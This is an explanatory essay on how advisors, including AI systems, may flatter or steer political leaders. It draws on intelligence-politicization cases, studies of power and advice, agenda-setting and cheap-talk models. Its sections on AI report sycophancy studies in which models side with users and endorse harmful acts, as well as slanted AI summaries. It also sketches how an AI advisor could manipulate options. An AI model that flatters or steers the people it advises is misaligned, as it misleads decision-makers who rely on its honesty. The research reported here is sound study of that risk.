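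*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) stresses the differences between oracles and language models. It argues that oracles were most useful for helping people discover what they already wanted, as when someone tosses a coin and feels disappointed by the result. An oracle's vague answer left people to do their own thinking, whereas a language model is always available, gives a specific and confident answer, and tends to agree with the user. In conversations from 1,015 people, those who had used sycophantic or biased models asked AI for judgments and decisions more often.

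The same paper describes a traditional oracle's answer as independent of the inclinations of the person asking. That is true of a coin toss, but Cleomenes got the answer he wanted from the Pythia through Cobon. An AI advisor is more like the whole establishment at Delphi, including Cobon, because the company that makes it chose its training and can change its answers. A government can inspect that company or take it to court.

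AI advice can also be right for good reasons. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz says language models aim to be convincing "with no regard for the truth". This is hard to reconcile with the medical licensing experiment, in which AI advice helped far more often than it hurt. A scorched shoulder blade holds no information about caribou, whereas a good model may provide information about gas turbines that the minister consulting it lacks. Leaders therefore have better grounds for trusting an AI advisor than Croesus had for trusting Delphi, and are more likely to keep trusting it.

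Some answers are easier to check than others. CASTAC, an association of anthropologists who study technology, published an account of programmers who consulted ChatGPT like an oracle while translating software from one programming language to another. They could run the code to see whether it worked. A president who asks whether a policy is constitutional can't test the answer that way. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) points out that he can look up the sources a chatbot cites, but that these may not be what produced its answer.

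The wording of the question also matters. In October 2026, South Korea's president and his opponents each published answers from Google's Gemini that supported their own side (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Whoever types the question has some of the power that Cleomenes had when he arranged what Delphi would decide. But an aide who suspects a slanted question can reword it and ask again within seconds, while a suspicious Spartan would have had to return to Delphi and ask the same priestess.

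## Why do leaders so often hear what they want to hear?

Leaders often hear what they want to hear because subordinates filter out bad news and because power seems to make people listen less. Much of the evidence on filtering comes from intelligence agencies, which governments pay to report unwelcome facts. After the worst failures, official inquiries have published many of the agencies' drafts, cables and dissents.

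In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) describes a small example from Baghdad in March 2005, when she was a junior analyst. Her briefing reported minimal progress and included a graph of rising attacks. A general who was due to speak to President George W. Bush in an hour sat down at her laptop, deleted the graph and changed minimal progress to progress. He told her to print the briefing, and she did. Bush could not question the general about the graph because he did not know it existed.

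### How close should analysts be to policymakers?

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who led the CIA's estimates office in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that analysts should keep their distance from policy. An analyst who helped design a policy wants it to succeed and tends to read doubtful evidence in its favor. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA from 1991 to 1993, worried more that analysts who were too far from policy would not know what a minister had to decide next week, and would write reports the minister had no reason to read.

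Both men took moderate positions. Kent also warned that analysts could be too remote to be useful, and in 1992 Gates gave CIA staff a speech on guarding against political pressure. But Gates's career illustrates the risk of closeness. At his confirmation hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting reports on the Soviet Union to suit the Reagan administration. He denied it, and the Senate confirmed him.

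An AI advisor could work more closely with a leader than any analyst Gates had in mind. It might draft a speech defending a policy in the morning and assess the policy's results in the afternoon.

The political scientist Joshua Rovner, who wrote *Fixing the Facts*, defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. In *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an interview with SMU, his university, he applies the term both to policymakers who press for a conclusion and to analysts who slant their findings to suit their own views.

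Policymakers can politicize analysis directly, by demanding a particular conclusion or appointing someone who will supply it. They can also do so indirectly, giving no order but signaling the answer they want by repeatedly asking the same question or giving access only to agreeable analysts. Curlee thinks the indirect form is probably the hardest to prove, because analysts who give in can tell themselves they were merely persuaded.

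Rovner traces most politicization to overselling, in which a leader exaggerates a threat or a success in public and then needs the official analysis to match. The leader initially pressures analysts in order to convince voters or legislators, and may still know the truth at that point. But the leader receives the same analysis, and Rovner says politicized analysts express far more confidence than patchy evidence allows.

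### Counting the enemy in Vietnam

In 1967 the US military command in Vietnam, under General William Westmoreland, put enemy strength at just under 300,000. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst who had studied captured documents, thought the true figure could be about twice as high. Much of the gap came from part-time village militias, which the military had counted carelessly for years.

President Johnson's government was telling the public that the enemy was running out of men. In August Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, cabled that counting the militias would put the total above 400,000. The command had spent months projecting an "image of success", and he objected that the press would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher figure. In September the CIA's negotiators gave way. The final estimate, in November, mentioned the militias without giving a number and listed political organizers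 separately from soldiers. Less than three months later, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

Curlee treats this as the classic case of direct manipulation and says that the scale of Tet exposed the suppressed numbers. The second claim is doubtful because roughly 80,000 fighters took part in the first attacks, well within the official count. Tet therefore discredited the claims of progress more than the count.

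Westmoreland also had a respectable argument about the militias. Many of their members were old men, women or teenagers with few weapons, and adding them would have made it look as if the enemy had suddenly grown. Adams replied that the militias laid many of the mines and traps that killed Americans. He later helped CBS make a documentary that accused Westmoreland's command of a conspiracy. Westmoreland sued for libel, but dropped the case in 1985 before the jury reached a verdict.

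Honest analysts could disagree about whether a villager with a grenade was a soldier, but Abrams's cable is damaging because he based his argument on what newspapers would print, which had no bearing on how many militia members there were.

### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. Much of the evidence for the biological weapons claim came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The nuclear claim relied on aluminum tubes that experts at the US Department of Energy thought were for ordinary rockets.

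The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's main judgments went beyond the evidence. It blamed groupthink, and found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgments about the weapons, though some Democrats on the committee disagreed. In 2008, a second Senate report, which most of the committee's Republicans opposed, compared the administration's public statements with the intelligence. Many of the statements about weapons matched what the agencies believed at the time, but the claims of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda did not.

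A presidential commission led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments. It too found that political pressure had not changed the conclusions, but it accepted that analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged doubt. The commission was not authorized to examine how policymakers used the intelligence.

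The commission was especially critical of the president's daily briefs, which were more alarming than the longer estimate. The briefs also repeated reports from very few sources under striking headlines, which made them look like many separate confirmations. The commission thought the agencies seemed to be selling their product to keep the president interested. The hypothetical politician who hears one AI system's opinion from four people likewise mistakes one source for several.

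Britain's inquiry, under John Chilcot, could examine the prime minister's conduct as well as the agencies'. It concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq "with a certainty that was not justified". Tony Blair's foreword to a 2002 dossier had said that intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but he found that the intelligence chiefs should have told Blair that their evidence had not established this beyond doubt.

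All three inquiries looked for direct politicization of the weapons intelligence and did not find it. They differ on who turned weak evidence into certainty, partly because only Chilcot and the later Senate report could examine what politicians had said. Their findings are less reassuring about indirect pressure. Analysts who could see that war was coming did not need to be told which conclusion was wanted, and could have sincerely told an investigator that nobody had pressured them.

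The inquiries also looked mainly at finished assessments. Curlee points out that a Pentagon office passed raw reports to senior officials outside the normal channels, while the dissents stayed classified. But politicization cannot explain the whole error, because the intelligence services of France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons.

### A Venezuelan gang

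The best-documented recent dispute concerns Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. In January 2025 Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, asked whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Curlee, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, relayed the question. She noticed that its wording nearly matched that of the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which allows a president to remove the citizens of an invading country.

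The National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts write joint assessments for all the US intelligence agencies, concluded in late February that Venezuela was probably not directing the gang. Trump invoked the act on March 15 anyway. Five days later The New York Times reported the analysts' conclusion.

*What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a timeline of what followed. On March 24 Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment. He wanted a new version that reflected "basic common sense". In an April 3 email to officials, quoted by Savage, Barnes and Haberman in The New York Times, Kent wrote that they needed to do some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or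 POTUS", meaning Gabbard and Trump.

The new version, dated April 7, kept the original conclusion. In May Gabbard dismissed the council's acting head, Mike Collins, and his deputy. Her office said the dismissals were meant to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence, according to Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

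CSIS also offers an innocent explanation for the March request. More than a month had passed since the first assessment, and officials had new interviews with detained migrants. The FBI found some of the interviews credible and partly dissented from the April version, while other agencies thought the migrants had reason to lie. Leaders are entitled to ask analysts to revisit an assessment when there is new evidence.

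The April email is harder to explain this way because, like Abrams's cable, it justifies changing a document by the effect the document would have on an audience. Gabbard's office called The New York Times's account "false and fabricated". But *Statement of Intelligence Vice Chairman Warner on Confirmation of Joe Kent* (2025), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the Senate Intelligence Committee received copies of the emails on May 21. Warner, a Democrat, opposed Kent's confirmation to another post, which the Senate approved that July by 52 votes to 44.

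In this case the analysts did not tell the president what he wanted to hear, and their memo became public after the Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained it through a records request. The dismissals may affect later assessments more than this one. Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic that many more CIA employees worry about political influence on analysis now than before Trump's return. The agency has not published the survey behind that report, and it is unclear how many people answered it.

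Curlee blames the White House's apparent surprise when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on the punishment of analysts. She is informed but not neutral, since the CIA fired her early in Trump's second term, as Nawaz and Vela reported for PBS. The administration maintains that it is removing bias that earlier leaders tolerated. Curlee accepts that the administration's review of a CIA assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election found some real problems, including a rushed timetable.

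Such complaints also predate the Trump administration. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2015 survey at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, during the campaign against Islamic State. More than 65% of respondents believed that their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, for reasons that included ordinary editorial disagreement as well as politics. *Is Someone Politicizing Intelligence on ISIS?* (Rovner, SMU) suggests that the analysts might simply have measured success differently. Those who counted dead fighters would see progress that those who looked at captured territory would not.

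Joe Kent resigned as director of the National Counterterrorism Center in March 2026 over the war with Iran. By November he was urging Trump to get rid of his national security advisers, whom he accused of misleading the president, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump official claims president is being misled by his own team* (2026).

### Do powerful people take less advice?

Leaders may ignore even candid analysts. Psychologists study this with estimation tasks, in which a participant guesses a quantity, sees an advisor's guess, and then gives a final answer. Someone who first guesses 100, sees a guess of 200, and then answers 130 has given the advice a weight of 30%.

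In 2011 the management researcher Kelly See and three colleagues published four studies in which more powerful people used advice less, and their greater confidence helped to explain why. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In the second, participants reported how powerful they felt and then did an estimation task. In the last two, the researchers made some participants feel more powerful than others before the task. In the fourth study, the more powerful participants also gave less accurate final answers.

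In 2012, Leigh Tost, Francesca Gino and Richard Larrick reported, also from four experiments, that people with little or ordinary power gave more weight to experts than to novices, while people who felt powerful discounted both about equally. The researchers attributed this partly to confidence and partly to competitiveness, as if taking an expert's advice meant losing to the expert. When they led powerful participants to feel cooperative toward their advisors, those participants did give experts more weight than novices. Harvard later found that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies. Those findings did not concern the 2012 paper, but they are a reason to want an independent replication.

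The conditions in these experiments are very different from those in a president's office. A feeling of power that a researcher creates in a few minutes may not resemble years of command, and other effects of such brief manipulations have proved hard to replicate. Experienced leaders may also have good reason to trust their own judgment. See's survey of professionals is closer to real life, but it cannot establish whether power made people ignore advice or whether people who ignore advice tend to gain power.

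If leaders resist advice partly out of competitiveness, they may resist AI advisors less. A minister may hate being corrected by a brilliant deputy who wants the minister's job, but feel no rivalry with a computer program.

### Flattery and "hubris syndrome"

For a 2011 study, Sun Hyun Park, James Westphal and Ithai Stern surveyed chief executives and the people around them at large and mid-sized US companies about flattery and "opinion conformity", which includes voicing agreement with the boss despite private doubts. They then compared the answers with what the companies did later.

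Chief executives who received more flattery and conformity had a higher opinion of their own strategic judgment and leadership. When their companies did badly, they were less likely to change strategy, and the poor performance was more likely to persist. Because these people were making consequential decisions at actual companies, this is better evidence about real leaders than laboratory tasks provide, but it is weaker evidence about causes because nobody assigned the flattery at random. A stubborn chief executive may teach subordinates to flatter, and some of the apparent conformity may be honest agreement with a persuasive boss.

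David Owen, a former British foreign secretary who trained as a doctor, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson went further in 2009, when they proposed that holding power can cause a personality disorder they called hubris syndrome. They listed 14 symptoms, such as contempt for advice and a belief that only history or God can judge one's actions. A diagnosis required at least three symptoms, including one of the five that are not part of any established disorder. They reviewed a century of US presidents and British prime ministers and diagnosed George W. Bush, David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair.

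The evidence for the syndrome is thin. Owen and Davidson worked from biographies and public records, did not examine the leaders, and knew how each career had ended. That knowledge matters because a leader's certainty can look like a symptom if the war that followed failed, but like resolve if it was won. Owen had also published a book on the hubris of Bush and Blair two years earlier, so he had already formed a view of them. The main psychiatric manuals do not recognize the condition, and the proposal is best read as a careful description of a familiar kind of politician.

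The research suggests that power makes people harder to advise and easier to flatter, and that confidence connects the two. Power raises people's confidence, which leads them to discount advice, and flattery raises it further. Experiments support the link between power and discounting advice, but the evidence on flattery comes from one survey of companies, so the whole chain is plausible but not proven.

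A leader who discounts all advice is hard for any advisor to steer. An advisor trying to capture such a leader would have to agree with most of what the leader already thought. Similarly, in economists' formal models of "yes-men", subordinates gain by reporting what they think the boss already believes.

### Flattery by machine

Training can make an AI system agreeable even though it has no career to protect. Yarhi-Milo (2026) warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Two large studies of sycophancy have tested whether agreeable AI advice changes people, and their results seem to contradict each other.

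Cheng and colleagues released the first version of their sycophancy study in October 2025. They tested AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. They chose posts where the forum had blamed the poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In another test, the models responded to statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and endorsed the act 47% of the time.

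They also had 800 people each recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it with an AI model over eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person either a model about as sycophantic as leading commercial products or one that was not sycophantic. Those who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in a similar experiment with imagined conflicts.

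Cheng and colleagues added a third experiment to the version they published in *Science* in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. In the new experiment, they told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference to how much sycophancy swayed them. But sycophancy had more effect on participants who saw its source as objective, which fits Yarhi-Milo's worry about leaders who take a chatbot for a neutral analyst.

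Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied choices instead of attitudes. They gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund or working out a tax bill. Most tasks paid participants real money depending on their choices. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

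The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although taking its advice at face value should have pushed them further apart. Without a chat, the two groups' final choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or roughly a fifth. Participants who chatted with it also made smaller errors in tasks that had a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the effect, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

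The most likely explanation is that the chatbot raised points people had not considered, including some against their own side, and that people had learned to discount its flattery. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less. But with the more sycophantic chatbot, which devoted 77% of its considerations to the user's side, the gap between the groups was almost the same as with no chat at all.

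That last result largely reconciles the two studies. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one and found that flattery made people surer of themselves. Conlon and Schwardmann found an effect in the same direction when they compared their two chatbots, with the groups ending up about 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more flattering one. Their headline result, however, comes from comparing a typical chatbot with no chatbot. For most of their tasks, the chatbot was harmless or helpful because its information outweighed its flattery.

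The subject matter also differed. Cheng and colleagues asked people about their own behavior in a quarrel, where pride is at stake and a chatbot has only one side of the story. On an investment or a tax bill, a chatbot has more facts to offer and the user has less to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to a person's identity. They cite an experiment on four divisive political issues in which standard models did not change attitudes, but deliberately sycophantic or critical ones sometimes did.

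The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Participants in the *Science* study preferred the sycophantic model to a blunter one, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one. People may enjoy some validation but tire of more. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models. Every model leaned toward the user on average, but they found no upward trend in this tendency since 2024.

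Both studies sampled ordinary US adults with little to lose, not heads of government or other powerful people. A president who asks whether a war is going well in some ways resembles the participants in the *Science* study, because the question is about the president's own conduct and an honest answer may be humiliating. Experience may help the president spot flattery, but See's results suggest that power could make it easier to dismiss the contrary points that moved Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. Staff who set up the system could also instruct it to be supportive, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and lose most of the benefit.

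The effect on a leader also depends on what the AI advisor replaces. Both studies compared a chatbot with a blunter chatbot or with nothing, but a leader's alternative is usually a person whose job depends on the leader's goodwill. In a ministry where officials expect to be fired for delivering bad news, a chatbot that presents the other side in 38% of its arguments may be the most critical advisor the minister has.

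## How does choosing the options give an advisor power?

An advisor can steer a leader without lies or flattery by acting as an agenda setter, someone who chooses which options the leader sees and in what order. How much power this gives the advisor depends mainly on what happens if the leader says no and whether the leader can ask for other options.

### Take it or leave it

Suppose a president must decide how much to spend on flood defenses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The president's ideal is 50, current spending is 20, and the advisor wants 90. The president dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and can only accept or reject what the advisor proposes. Rejection leaves spending at 20, which is 30 points from the ideal, so the president will accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away. The advisor therefore proposes 80, which is close to what the advisor wanted but leaves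 the president no better off than before.

If current spending is 45, the president is 5 points from the ideal of 50 and will accept no more than 55. If current spending is 5, the president will accept up to 95, so the advisor can get the full 90. The advisor therefore gains most when current policy is furthest from what the leader wants.

The advisor loses all this power if the president can amend the proposal, because the president will cross out 80 and write 50. Asking for other options also works if one of them is near 50, but an advisor who offers 75, 80 and 85 gives up very little of it.

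Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this "setter model" with local budgets in mind. In some US states, school officials proposed a budget and residents voted yes or no. The officials wanted more money than the typical voter did, perhaps because they believed the schools needed it. The fallback if residents voted no could be arbitrary; in Oregon, it depended on a district's spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year. Romer and Rosenthal also concluded that voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting the budget then no longer means having no schools, and officials have less to threaten voters with.

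The model covers a single decision in which the setter knows exactly what the voters will accept and nobody else can make a proposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. A US president faces a similar situation when Congress sends over a spending bill, which the president must sign or veto as a whole, but presidents can usually tell their own staff to rethink the options.

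The energy minister with the gas plant could have done so too, instead of choosing from the three options in her summary. The summary also made doing nothing look dangerous by opening with last winter's near-blackout. In the setter model, the advisor has to take the status quo as given, but an advisor who writes the summary can make a status quo of 45 feel like one of 20. If the advisor does this by misreporting facts, the problem is biased expertise as well as agenda setting.

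### Votes that go in circles

When leaders decide as a group, the order of the options can matter as much as which options are listed. Suppose three ministers must choose between the gas plant, the power line and a set of large batteries, and rank them as follows.

| Minister | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Plant | Line | Batteries |
| Foreign affairs | Line | Batteries | Plant |
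| Environment | Batteries | Plant | Line |

Two of the three ministers prefer the plant to the line, two prefer the line to the batteries, and two prefer the batteries to the plant, so no option beats both of the others. An official who wants the plant can ask the ministers to choose first between the line and the batteries. The line wins that vote and then loses to the plant. The official could get either of the other options the same way, because whichever option enters last will win.

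The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that such cycles are very common when policies vary in two or more ways, such as how much to spend and who should pay. Unless opinions balance perfectly, a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he adds that the chain can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

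An agenda setter's power has limits. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) points out that the setter must know every voter's preferences, and that voters must be willing to support proposals they only barely prefer. Moving a group from a moderate policy to an extreme one typically takes an impractically long series of votes, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other, and the ministers would probably notice either one.

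Voters can also look ahead. The foreign minister may realize that voting for the line, her favorite, will only lead to a win for the plant, her last choice. If she votes for the batteries instead, they win the first round and then beat the plant, and the official's scheme backfires.

But looking ahead does not always protect the voters. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, studied a setter who can choose each new proposal after seeing the last vote, instead of announcing the whole sequence in advance. In a wide range of settings, this setter gets exactly the policy she wants, even though the voters understand what she is doing. In one of their examples, all three voters prefer the existing policy to the one they end up with. Each step toward it still passes, because at every stage two of the three expect that voting no would let her lead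 them to something they like even less.

The result requires a known final round. Other researchers have found that the setter's power is much weaker when negotiations can go on indefinitely. Ali and colleagues conclude that an agenda setter benefits from inventing a deadline, so an official who says that the cabinet must settle everything by midnight may be gaining power over the outcome as well as keeping order.

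In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy found that committee chairs in the laboratory arranged the agenda to suit themselves, but also returned favors more often than other members did. The other members rarely punished them for setting the agenda in their own interest.

### The flying club

Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried agenda control on a real group before they studied it in the laboratory. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed the choice to a few hundred possible fleets, and the members disagreed strongly about them. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). They split the decision into a series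 of votes, each of which ruled out some of the remaining fleets. They expected this series to end in the kind of fleet they wanted, and it did.

They then gave groups of students a set of options and paid each student according to what the group chose, so that they knew everyone's preferences. By changing only the agenda, they could lead groups with the same preferences to different choices, usually the ones their model had predicted.

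Plott and Levine claimed only that an agenda alone could control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew how wide the range was. They also knew more about the group's preferences than most officials would, because they had either set the students' preferences themselves or sat through months of club discussions. An AI system that reads every minister's emails and meeting notes might know as much about a cabinet.

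The voting results apply to cabinets, boards and legislatures, where majority preferences can go in circles. They don't apply to a president who decides alone, so an advisor to one person has to rely on limiting the options or making some look better than others.

### Option Two

Henry Kissinger, who became President Nixon's national security adviser in 1969, described how a government department that had to offer a choice would put its preferred policy between two absurd ones. In extracts from his memoirs that appeared in Time's *Special Section*, he wrote that a president who knew nothing could keep the departments happy by "blindly choosing Option Two of any three choices". The president formally has three options, but in practice this is the setter model, because only one of them is serious.

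Nixon had tried to prevent this. According to The Harvard Crimson, he dreaded receiving a single recommendation, often a compromise between agencies, which he could only accept or reject. His White House therefore asked each agency for options, and Kissinger and his staff screened them. Morton Halperin, who designed the system, wanted the president to have a real choice. The New York Review of Books judges that Kissinger dominated the system from the start and that the policy reviews soon became "empty formalities". The power to set the agenda had moved from the departments to Kissinger's office. His story about Option Two describes a common trick well, but it also flatters Kissinger, who was supposed to protect Nixon from that trick.

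The absurd options in Kissinger's story work as decoys, which are options that the advisor doesn't expect anyone to choose but that make another option look better. Psychologists have found decoy effects mainly in studies of students and shoppers, so the evidence is weaker for a president who has seen many option papers.

### Do politicians fall for wording?

There is better evidence on how politicians respond to framing and defaults. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with ordinary citizens on a series of hypothetical decisions.

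One question put to the 154 politicians was a classic puzzle about a disease that will kill 600 people. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014) describes its two versions. Some politicians could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Others could accept 400 certain deaths or take a two-in-three chance that everyone would die. Both versions offer the same choice, because saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet the *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* report that 41% of politicians gambled when the question was about lives saved, and 80% when it was about deaths. Among citizens, the figures were 36% and 71%. The effect was clear in Belgium and Canada but uncertain in Israel, where only 29 politicians answered.

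In another experiment, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans. One promised 3% growth with a 3% budget deficit, and the other 5% growth with a 5% deficit. The researchers told some politicians that the first plan was already in place, and told the rest that the second was. The first plan was chosen by 69% of those who thought it was the status quo and 34% of those who thought it was the alternative, so the label changed about a third of the votes.

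Making politicians feel more accountable for their answers made no clear difference in either experiment. The first result is more worrying than the second, because changing one's mind about 600 lives over wording is hard to defend, while preferring the current economic plan may be sensible given the drawbacks of changing it. In both experiments, the politicians also gave quick answers to invented questions, without staff, opponents or consequences. Sheffer and Loewen's *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* found a similar framing effect among 440 local politicians in the United States, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance. It remains unclear how much of the effect would remain after a week of argument in a real cabinet.

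The order of a list can also matter. Candidates listed first on a ballot tend to gain a few votes, mostly in contests where voters know little about any of the candidates. A minister is more likely to ask for a list when she doesn't know the subject, which is also when the order should sway her more.

### What AI advisors do all day

Summarizing, ranking, shortlisting and drafting are ordinary uses of an AI advisor, and each involves some of the choices that Kissinger's departments made. A shortlist comes closest to the setter model. If a minister asks for three candidates to run a regulator, the person the system ranked fourth has no more chance of being chosen than someone it never considered. A draft letter leaves the minister free to amend it. In the model, that freedom would end the advisor's power, but amending takes time, and a minister at the end of a long day may send the draft unchanged.

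Studies of AI summaries have found slant and omission that no one appears to have intended. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in England, made copies that changed only the person's sex, and had language models summarize both versions. Google's Gemma emphasized health problems more, and described them more bluntly, when the notes were about a man. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A social worker who read only Gemma's summaries might conclude that the women needed less help, even though each summary could look reasonable by itself.

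The same year, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific research. In a direct comparison, the AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to make broad generalizations. A summary could turn a finding about some patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The qualification it left out might have given a minister the reason to reject a policy.

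Both studies used models that are now old, and current ones may behave differently. Neither measured whether a summary changed anyone's decision, which is a separate question from whether AI systems tilt their advice.

An AI advisor also makes it much easier to get past a narrow set of options. Nixon needed a new bureaucracy to get more options out of his departments, but a president can get ten more from a chatbot within a minute, without offending any officials. In the flood defense example, one of the ten would probably be close to 50. This is an improvement over the departments that Kissinger described, as long as the advisor is honest. An advisor trying to steer the president toward 80 can supply ten absurd options as easily as two.

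## How much can a leader learn from a biased expert?

A leader can learn a lot from an expert with a small bias and nothing from one with a large bias, even if both experts know everything about the subject. In the theory of advice, bias is the gap between the decision the advisor wants and the one that is best for the leader. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a leader can learn from "cheap talk", which is advice that the leader cannot verify from an advisor who faces no penalty for what they say.

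### Low, medium or high

Suppose again that a president must decide how much to spend on flood defenses, this time on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount, t, depends on the flood risk, which only the advisor knows. Before hearing any advice, the president thinks every amount is equally likely to be right. The advisor always wants to spend a little more than t, and this extra is the bias, b. Unlike an agenda setter, the advisor can only talk, and the president can choose any amount, a. The president loses (a − t)² and the advisor loses (a − t − b)², so each loses far more from a large miss than from a small one.

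The president cannot rely on exact figures from a biased advisor. Suppose the advisor's bias, b, is 0.05. If the president believed every figure, an advisor who knew that 0.40 was right would recommend 0.45. A president who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the advisor would recommend 0.50 instead, and the president would have to subtract more.

Vague advice can be informative because it rules out small exaggerations. Suppose the advisor says only whether the right amount is low, medium or high, and the president spends the midpoint of that range. When the right amount is low, an advisor who wants slightly more must choose between saying "low" and getting slightly too little, or saying "medium" and getting far too much. The advisor may prefer to say "low".

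For this to hold, an advisor who knows that the right amount lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between them. Let L and U be the lengths of the lower and upper ranges. The lower midpoint is L/2 below the boundary, the upper midpoint is U/2 above it, and the amount the advisor wants is b above it. That amount is equally far from both midpoints when L/2 + b = U/2 − b, which gives U = L + 4b. Each range must therefore be longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

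When b is 0.05, each range is 0.2 longer than the last. Three ranges fit on the scale, with lengths of about 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. Four do not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the others would have lengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. The president spends 0.067 after hearing "low", 0.3 after "medium" and 0.733 after "high". "High" covers more than half the scale because the advisor is most tempted to exaggerate upward.

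Heller (2026), in *Cheap talk and strategic communication*, calculates the president's remaining uncertainty as the average squared error, or variance. It is 0.083 with no advice and about 0.016 with advice from an expert with a bias of 0.05. The last column below follows from Heller's figures.

| Bias | Most messages possible | Remaining variance | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 96% |
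| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.25, a second range would have to be longer than the first by 1, the length of the whole scale. The advisor can therefore convey nothing, even though both the advisor and the leader want to spend more when the flood risk is higher.

Capture cannot happen in this model. The president knows the advisor's bias and interprets the advice correctly, so spending is right on average and the bias only makes the advice vaguer. The vagueness also hurts the advisor, which would do better if it could commit to telling the truth.

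The table gives the best case. There is always another equilibrium in which the advisor's messages carry no information and the president ignores them, though Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, gives several reasons to expect the most informative one. He also notes that cheap talk can convey information only if the advisor's wishes vary with the facts. A contractor who wants the largest possible sea wall, whatever the flood risk, will always give the same advice. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem still holds.

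### A second opinion

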